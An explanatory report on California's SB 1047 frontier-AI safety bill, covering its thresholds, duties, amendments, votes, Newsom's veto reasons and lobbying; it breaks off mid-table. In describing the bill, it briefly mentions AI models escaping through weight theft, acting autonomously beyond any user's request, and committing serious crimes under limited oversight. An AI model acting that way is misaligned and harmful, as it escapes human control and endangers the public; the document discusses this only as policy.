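# Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing California's SB 1047

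## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it reach the governor?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest and most expensive AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, like those behind the leading chatbots. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill measured the wrong thing, overlooked smaller models and risky uses, and lacked an empirical basis. People have argued since about whether those were good reasons and whether they were what moved him, and both arguments depend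 on details of the bill.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) contains the full enrolled text, the final version that the legislature sent to Newsom. The bill's opening findings describe the danger that Wiener had in mind: without proper human control, future AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction or tools for cyberattack. The safety duties concern harms on that scale and did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or online privacy.

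### Which models the bill covered

An AI model of this kind is, at bottom, a very large set of numbers (its "weights") that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, a developer's computers run examples through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights to make the error smaller, again and again. All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers in the floating-point format that computers use for decimals. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The training compute of a model is the total number of these operations that went into training it. (FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works, is a different quantity.)

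The bill set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. It defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that just met this definition would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold at full speed. Real training would take longer because it never keeps the hardware fully busy.

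SB 1047 would have applied to a "covered model", defined as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million. The developer would have reasonably assessed that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, excluding salaries and data. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million would have fallen outside the bill, as would one that cost $150 million but used 9 × 10^25 operations.

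The operation count decided whether a model was covered if computing cost more than one dollar per 10^18 operations, and the dollar figure decided it if computing cost less. At fifty cents, for example, a developer could have run up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. So if computing kept getting cheaper, the compute a developer could use without any duties would have risen automatically.

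The bill would have applied a separate test to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties for it. Unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies with less fine-tuning would have counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer's duty of care would have extended to them.

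The compute figures were provisional. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government, had to issue regulations updating both of them. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models that people had identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and comments from academics, industry and open-source developers. A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve the result. If the agency issued nothing, the original figures stayed in force. The dollar figures were another matter: they moved only with inflation. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute line as far as it liked without ever reaching a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. (Whether compute and cost were sensible measures at all is a separate dispute.)

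### What developers would have had to do

Almost every duty referred back to the term "critical harm", which had four categories:

1. the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
2. cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
3. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
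4. other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, how it would test for critical harm, and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was complying. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance. The company would also have had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

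The developer would also have needed the means to carry out a "full shutdown", which the press called a kill switch. This meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. A developer using the switch would have had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill required developers to assess, before using or releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill forbade release. It held developers to "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Courts were to weigh four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's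 protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. Developers would also have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

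SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and to reports about models too small to be covered. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

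Only the Attorney General could sue over breaches of the safety duties. The main fine applied where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be roughly $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders.

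The Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two each, leaving the governor's appointees with a majority. The board would have had the final say over the bill's compute thresholds, and its approval would have been required for the agency's binding rules for auditors and its guidance on preventing critical harms.

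The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others without access to large machines. This provision would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it.

### How the August amendments changed it

Legislators amended the bill ten times, with the last substantial rewrite in August 2024. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes each change. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, and he presented the changes as reasonable concessions. The official digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) support his account on the main points.

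| Provision | Before August | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency and the Attorney General |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement with no perjury clause |
| Main fines on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or imminent danger |
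| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar minimum | No developer duties below $10 million |
| Size of the board | Five members | Nine members |
| First outside audit | 2028 | 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

Most of these changes narrowed the bill, but those in the last two rows expanded it. Audits would have started two years sooner, and the public would have seen documents that would previously have gone only to a regulator. According to a TechCrunch report cited in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, many of the amendments followed proposals from the AI company Anthropic, though Wiener did not take all of the company's suggestions. The bill Newsom received no longer included the perjury clause, the new state division or fines before any harm had occurred, so later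 objections to those provisions do not apply to it.

### The votes

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that opposition to the bill came late. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Three Assembly committees then approved it, 8–0 in June, 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August.

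The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48–16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists every member by name. Seven of the sixteen votes against came from Democrats, Newsom's own party. Other accounts give different counts. On the day, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 for Bloomberg, and CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15. A press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15. The reporters and Wiener's staff probably took their numbers before the roll was final. Forty-one is exactly the majority that a bill needs in the 80-seat Assembly, and the same day's Journal notes members changing their votes on other bills after the count.

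Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote again. It agreed to the changes 30–9 on 29 August (Wiener's office again misreported the count slightly, as 29–9).

### How a California veto works

The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) gives 30 September as his deadline to sign or veto it. In California, a bill that the governor neither signs nor returns by the deadline becomes law, so Newsom had to veto SB 1047 to stop it. He did so one day before the deadline. To veto a bill, the governor returns it, with any objections, to the house where it began. SB 1047 began in the Senate, so his veto message opens by addressing the Senate's members.

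The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a list which Senate staff compiled that October, gives 27 as the number of Senate votes required for SB 1047. The final text had received 30 of the Senate's 40 votes, enough for an override if those senators voted the same way again. In the Assembly, an override needed 54 of 80 votes, six more than the bill had received, although another 15 members had not voted.

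The legislature did not try to override the veto. It had finished its regular business for the year on 31 August, before Newsom acted, and the chance to override lapsed when the two-year session ended on 30 November 2024. After that, reviving any part of SB 1047 required a new bill. The last entry in the bill's history, from the day of the veto, still lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

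## What reasons does the veto message give?

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) is a three-page letter to the State Senate that begins with a short, neutral summary of the bill. Newsom then praises California's AI industry, which by his count includes 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and accepts a responsibility to regulate it. He calls other AI bills that the legislature sent him that year "thoughtful" and says they respond to "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work. This sets up a contrast with SB 1047, which was mainly about dangers from future models, before he criticizes the bill.

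### The four objections

The argument starts in the fifth paragraph. Newsom writes that the key question is whether a law should apply according to "the cost and number of computations" behind a model, or according to "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He does not answer directly, but his wording leaves little doubt that he favors the second, since hardly anyone would choose to disregard actual risks. He is objecting to size thresholds, which are legal tests that apply duties only above a set amount of training compute, training cost or company revenue. These tests use something measurable as a proxy for danger, and Newsom's complaint is that size does not always match danger. He does not explain how a regulator would determine a model's actual risks before deciding whether the law applied to it.

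Newsom then says that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models" may turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so. He is predicting both that small models will become dangerous and that the public will stop worrying about them because a law exists for the big ones. He hedges both predictions ("could", "may") and gives no evidence for either. The sentence about smaller models ends with a loosely connected remark about the "potential expense" of curtailing innovation, which is the closest he comes to saying that the bill would hold the industry back.

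In the seventh paragraph, Newsom objects that SB 1047 ignores whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them. Ben Fritz and a colleague give an example in a news report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*: a small model may help run an electrical grid while a large one answers customer-service questions. Newsom is contrasting model-based rules, which put duties on a model's developer regardless of how the model is later used, with use-based rules, which depend on where and for what purpose someone deploys an AI system. Use-based rules usually focus on high-risk uses such as hiring, medical care or running a power grid.

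"Basic functions" describes the bill loosely, however. As Mowshowitz points out, SB 1047 set no standards for functions. It would have required developers to test and safeguard a covered model before releasing it, but a shop that then used the model to answer e-mails would have had no duties. Newsom's complaint makes more sense if it is about developers, who would have owed the same duties for a model that did only trivial work as for one that ran a power station.

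Newsom's remaining objection is about evidence. He refuses to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He does not define "empirical trajectory analysis", which is not a standard term. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes an emailed statement from the same day, according to which outside experts were to produce such an analysis of frontier models, "their capabilities and attendant risks". So he probably meant a study of how quickly models are improving, where that leads and what dangers come with it.

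This objection concerns how the legislature prepared the bill, not its contents. The same text could pass if someone first did the analysis and the results supported it.

Newsom adds that regulation must be adaptable and "keep pace with the technology", but does not mention that a state agency would have updated the bill's compute thresholds every year. He cites the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was then writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of work based on evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's auditing rules to be consistent with it. Both provisions would have tied the law to the kind of expert work he was recommending, though neither amounts to a trajectory analysis.

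### What Newsom conceded

Newsom also concedes several points to the bill's supporters. He agrees with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts. "Safety protocols must be adopted", he writes, and "bad actors" should face severe consequences that the state can enforce. He disagrees with people who see no problem to solve, and with those who think a state has no role in regulating risks to national security. He adds that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress does nothing.

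These concessions rule out some common arguments against the bill as Newsom's stated reasons. People who think that catastrophic risk is a fantasy, or that only the federal government should regulate AI, can welcome the veto, but the letter does not support either view.

It is less clear how much the concessions commit Newsom to. Mowshowitz found them hard to reconcile with the veto, because SB 1047 mainly required developers to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the veto wise, read them in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* as a clear intention to regulate AI further, with California as the country's main AI regulator if need be. The text allows for both reactions. Newsom promises to work on "legislation and regulation", but he sets no date and names no duty he would place on a developer, so he could keep that promise with a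 law much weaker than SB 1047 or with a stronger one.

Newsom's refusal to wait for a catastrophe is also in some tension with the kind of risk he says he wants to regulate. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, picked out his preference for risks that are "specific, known" and "demonstrable". If "known" means that the harm has already happened, the state would have to wait for harm before acting. The two positions are consistent if a risk can be demonstrated in advance, for instance by a test in which a model gives real help with making a weapon. SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests and record the results, so on this reading the bill would have produced some of the evidence he complained was missing.

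### What he did not mention

Newsom does not mention the shutdown capability, the outside audits, the whistleblower protections, the fines or the developers' liability for harm. He also does not mention start-ups or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. He mentions the Board of Frontier Models and the duties of computing providers only in his summary of the bill, and he does not criticize them there.

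The letter's silence on these provisions is weak evidence about what Newsom thought, because the letter is short and a governor does not have to list every objection. But it limits what anyone can attribute to the letter. If worries about open-weight models decided the veto, Newsom kept them out of his stated reasons. Legislators could also have kept all these provisions in the next bill, changed its scope and supplied the analysis, without going against any objection in the letter.

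Newsom did not mention start-ups, but Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman who had opposed the bill, thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that the letter treats the exemption for small models as a fault, although the exemption was meant to spare small companies. Newsom's "false sense of security" argument conflicts with the reason Pelosi gave for thanking him.

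### Too far and not far enough

Wiener responded on the day of the veto, accusing Newsom of complaining that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gave a similar impression, reporting in successive paragraphs that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping".

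The two complaints are compatible because they are about different models. The legal scholar Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the minimum driving age of sixteen to explain how a rule can err in both directions. The rule is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it stops some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it lets some irresponsible adults drive.

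A law is under-inclusive if it leaves out some models dangerous enough to need covering, and over-inclusive if it covers some that aren't. A law can be both at once. On Newsom's account, SB 1047 is both, because it leaves out dangerous small models and covers large models that do only harmless work. The letter is therefore consistent, and Wiener's charge fails on this point.

The argument is consistent, but that does not make it a good reason for a veto. As Schauer says, we set a driving age even though we know it fits its purpose badly, because a general rule nearly always misfits some cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom appointed, takes a similar view of AI thresholds, calling them "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A flaw that nearly all rules share cannot be enough to reject one of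 them. The rule should be compared with the alternative, and on 29 September the immediate alternative was no such law.

With no law, no models are covered. Nobody carries a needless burden, but every dangerous model, large or small, is left out. The fact that SB 1047 missed some small models therefore cannot, by itself, be a reason to prefer no law.

A "false sense of security" would make partial protection worse than none if people dropped other precautions because SB 1047 existed, and those precautions were worth more than the bill. Newsom gives no reason to expect this, and he could easily have addressed the risk by signing the bill and warning in a signing message that small models needed attention too. He used a signing message that same day to order further work on a different AI bill. The complaint that the bill went too far is a better reason for a veto, if its burdens were heavy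 enough, and so is the hope of a better bill the following year.

Use-based rules could in principle correct both errors by covering a small model in a hospital and exempting a large one in a call center, so Newsom's stated preference for them is coherent. But his letter also uses a broader idea of danger than the bill did. Wiener wanted to prevent catastrophes, while Newsom's examples of high risk include the handling of sensitive data. A law against catastrophes does not become under-inclusive just because it misses a small model that leaks medical records. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which harms the law should prevent, though Newsom presented it as a disagreement about how to measure danger.

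Other critics doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, asked whether anyone in California believed that he had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Wiener made a related complaint, saying he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office while "there was time to make changes to the bill". Both points concern Newsom's sincerity, which cannot be settled from the letter's reasoning. Piper's version is also a little unfair, since "not comprehensive enough" summarizes one paragraph of the letter and leaves out the objections about uses and evidence.

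Wiener also saw a contradiction in saying "that the risks are urgent but we must move with caution". These two claims are compatible too. A person can think the state should act soon and still want a study first, as long as the study would finish before the danger arrives. The letter sets no deadline for a study.

Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. His office also cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety a higher priority. This shows that informed people were worried, but it is not the analysis Newsom had asked for of where AI capabilities were heading.

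### The announcements of the same day

Newsom's office announced the veto alongside other news in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The headline does not mention the veto, but the opening sentence does, and describes SB 1047 as falling short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution".

The first item in the package was expert advice. Newsom had asked three academics to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The three later led the expert group that delivered its final report in June 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). According to Fortune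 (2024), Li was already a vocal opponent of SB 1047 who had written that it would harm American innovation, and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. This gave the bill's supporters reason to wonder how open the inquiry would be, though it does not make her a poor judge of the evidence.

Newsom also expanded the state's own study of AI risks. He signed SB 896, a bill by Senator Bill Dodd that requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure. The office was already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy supply. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) ordered it to do the same for water and then for communications, and he wrote of threats that "could lead to mass casualty events". The sector-by-sector plan fits his interest in where people use AI. But the office's partners were the makers of the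 largest models, and he had just faulted SB 1047 for concentrating on that group. SB 896 gave its tasks to state agencies and set no safety duties for developers. The governor's office also promised talks with unions and employers about generative AI at work.

The last item was a list of AI bills that Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days. The veto message says "over a dozen", while the press release from the Office of the Governor of California says 17. Ball repeated 17 as Newsom's own count, and the public broadcaster KQED wrongly attributed it to the veto message. But the list in the press release has 18 entries, and MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also counts 18.

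Going by the release's descriptions, four of the 18 bills deal with sexual imagery and three with election content. Two each cover health care, education, and digital replicas of performers and other people, and two settle definitions. Most of these fit Newsom's preference for "specific, known risks". Two others require AI developers to make disclosures, one about training data and one about labeling AI-generated content, so he was willing to regulate developers directly in the same month. The last, SB 896, is the only one on the list that addresses mass-casualty threats.

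## Who pressed Newsom to sign or veto, and what did he say beforehand?

By the time the legislature presented SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September 2024, opponents had spent more than three weeks asking him to veto it. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a Senate tally of more than 150 organizations and people against the bill, over three times as many as supported it. The tally includes everyone who took a position and counts one person the same as a national trade group.

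### The case for a veto

The large companies lobbied legislators first. Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Google warned that the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for building AI. CalMatters (2024) reported both letters in mid-August, along with one from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who feared that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech".

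Few start-ups train models large enough for SB 1047 to have covered, so their objection was indirect. Many build products on open-source models that companies such as Meta give away. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing these models if the law made them responsible for how others used them. This worry had some basis, since the bill's duty of care extended to cheaply modified copies.

Other claims about the bill were wrong. Y Combinator and the founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. At that point, the bill threatened jail only for people who lied to the state about their models, under a perjury clause that legislators removed in August. Lovely's *Lies and deception* collects more examples. Andreessen Horowitz, a $43 billion venture capital firm, said developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly misuse their models, but the bill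 required "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty. Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would devastate open source, though the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside a developer's control. Li did not disclose there that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company. Lovely is a harsh critic of the firm, but anyone can check the points about the bill against its text.

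In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had predicted on a podcast in June that other states would follow California's example.

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto the bill before the full Assembly had voted on it. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes this as a rare move into state politics. They wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" (quoted in Roll Call, 2024).

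An Assembly committee amended the bill the same day. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker, with a copy to Newsom, that the changes had improved the bill but that it should still not pass. They argued that the tests and standards it relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law. They also doubted that it would work, because a developer could release a model in another state and Californians could download it. They therefore thought federal control of the physical tools needed to make weapons of mass destruction would be a better defense against those weapons. They objected that the bill dealt with speculative misuse when people were already using AI for scams and fake pornography. But they supported the public computing cluster, the whistleblower protections and the new requirement to publish safety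 documents.

Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the U.S. House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in a statement covered in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). She criticized it again on the radio on 29 August. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, she denied opposing it because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, a suggestion first reported by Politico. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener's, wrote that the bill needed more work.

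OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August and copied Newsom. It argued that the federal government has the expertise to deal with weapons of mass destruction, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The company saw a role for states in narrower matters such as biased hiring and deepfakes. Newsom signed several bills on such matters in September.

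The trade associations wrote directly to Newsom. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work and deter small businesses from using open-source models. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, and its co-signers told him the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress, another trade group, announced a coalition letter in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The signers included local business groups and the R Street Institute, a think tank. The software industry group SIIA (2024) and others followed on 30 August with warnings about innovation, the state's economy and national security.

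These letters were not fully independent of one another. OpenAI relied on Lofgren and Pelosi, the Chamber of Commerce on Lofgren and Khanna, and Pelosi on Li. Someone in the governor's office who read them all would have seen the same few arguments repeated, each time with a more impressive list of supporters.

### The case for signing

Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI's letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. Amodei listed pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision but did not ask him to sign the bill.

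The first benefit on the list was honesty about safety protocols. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had voluntary protocols, but nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to have a protocol and tell the truth about it. The second benefit was that tying liability to the protocol's quality would give companies a reason to write good ones. Amodei also expected the bill to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risks. He thought a company like his could manage the cost of compliance. Anthropic already had a protocol, so it had less to fear from this requirement than a company without one.

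Amodei worried that the state agency's rules for auditors might lead to enforcement before any harm had happened, and that the Attorney General could also seek court orders at that stage. He disliked the short deadlines for reporting incidents and thought the whistleblower protections were too broad. But he expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

Amodei's letter also contains an answer to OpenAI's. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought serious misuse might come within one to three years. In the meantime, he wrote, California could draw on federal expertise by using guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

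Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California should "probably" pass the bill. His support may have had little influence on Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that the two had fallen out as Musk moved to the right and threatened to take his companies out of the state.

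AI company employees who supported the bill were often going against their employer's position. Lovely counts over a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic who backed it. Employees told Newsom that its requirements were "feasible and appropriate", as quoted in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. On 23 August, former OpenAI staff wrote to him and the leaders of both houses, warning in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing to build systems smarter than people might create a risk of "unprecedented cyberattacks" or help with biological weapons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had publicly backed the bill earlier that month.

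In September, the actors Mark Hamill and Fran Drescher and the director J.J. Abrams signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Drescher was president of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had already written to him separately. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, that earlier letter read as if the union's main concern was AI that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. The open letter dealt more with catastrophic risk.

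Both campaigns continued until the end. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that Meta held events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill, while Wiener held an online press conference with doctors, youth groups and the National Organization for Women. KQED's *California Blinks* describes how industry insiders on both sides heavily lobbied the governor's office.

### What the polls measured

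Supporters often said that the public was with them, and the polls they cited mostly support this, though it is unclear how much the answers meant. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents published a poll whose question was loaded against the bill. Supporters then worked with some opponents on a fairer wording, and Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. The blog's account comes from anonymous people in the campaign for the bill and does not say who paid for either poll. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that a national YouGov poll found support near 80 percent, but most people in a national sample cannot vote for California's governor.

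Few respondents can have known much about a bill on training compute before they were polled, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it. That is why the two sides fought over the wording. A 37-point lead on a question that both sides helped write is still good evidence that most Californians liked the idea, but much weaker evidence that they would have blamed Newsom for a veto.

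### Lobbying and donations

Companies that lobby in California report a total for each quarter and do not have to divide it by bill, as CalMatters explains. No official figure therefore exists for what anyone spent on SB 1047. The published figures cover much more than this bill:

| Company | Period in 2024 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook together | January–June | Nearly $800,000 | SB 1047 and dozens of other policies |
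| Google | July–September | $10.7 million | More than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies |
| Amazon | July–September | More than $918,000 | All state lobbying |
| Meta | July–September | Nearly $366,000 | All state lobbying |

Google's $10.7 million was the largest quarterly total in a decade, but $9.75 million of it went to two associations that ran advertisements against a pair of bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and SB 1047 was one of more than 30 items. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work against his bill inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that more of it happened online.

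CalMatters reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. The company was also lobbying on other AI bills, including one against discrimination by automated systems, so the hire cannot be attributed to SB 1047 alone.

The donations are also hard to connect to the veto. On 13 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. Newsom received none of it, and the legislators had already voted. The industry's large gifts to Newsom came in 2021, when more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including former Google head Eric Schmidt and investor Ron Conway, each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. SB 1047 was still years away, so nobody gave that money with the bill in mind. The gifts are evidence of a long relationship, which the Los Angeles Times traces back to Newsom's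 years as mayor of San Francisco.

Filings like these show which companies paid for access, how much effort they made, roughly when, and which bills and offices they listed. The timing is coarse because the third quarter, July to September, covers both the fight in the legislature and the fight over the veto. The filings don't show what lobbyists told Newsom or what he would have done otherwise. Companies also tend to spend most when a decision is close, whichever way the official is leaning.

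The same groups did not always win. In 2024 Newsom signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of both NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. The spending totals do not show whether lobbying led him to veto SB 1047.

### What Newsom said before the veto

Newsom spoke about the risks of overregulation months before he had to decide. At a symposium on generative AI in May, he said it was important to respond when inventors such as Hinton called for regulation, but warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it were to "chase a shiny object". In mid-August he had still not taken a public position on SB 1047.

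Newsom made his fullest public remarks at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where he spoke with its chief executive, Marc Benioff. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. *TODAY* (2024), the event notice from the Office of the Governor of California, gives the date as 17 September, twelve days before the veto. Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes on stage, then discussed SB 1047, which was still unsigned.

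Newsom said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", according to Fortune (2024), and that this was hard with SB 1047 because of its outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also spoke about California's position, saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Of the possible harm to open source, he said only, "I'm processing that." But he also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said many of its strongest promoters shared.

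At the same conference, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that he had just listened backstage to two AI leaders, one telling him to sign and the other telling him not to. The paper also quotes him as saying, days before the veto, that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and that his view of such a bill depends on "who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking. If he meant it, access to him mattered a good deal, though the backstage debate suggests that both sides had some. In mid-September he presented himself as undecided, but a governor might do that even if he had largely made up his mind.

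His remarks and his veto message overlap less than one might expect. The table compares both with the main arguments that opponents had made.

| Argument | Who made it | Newsom at Dreamforce | Veto message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill would discourage open-source models | Meta, Lofgren and Eshoo, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Stated as a worry | Absent |
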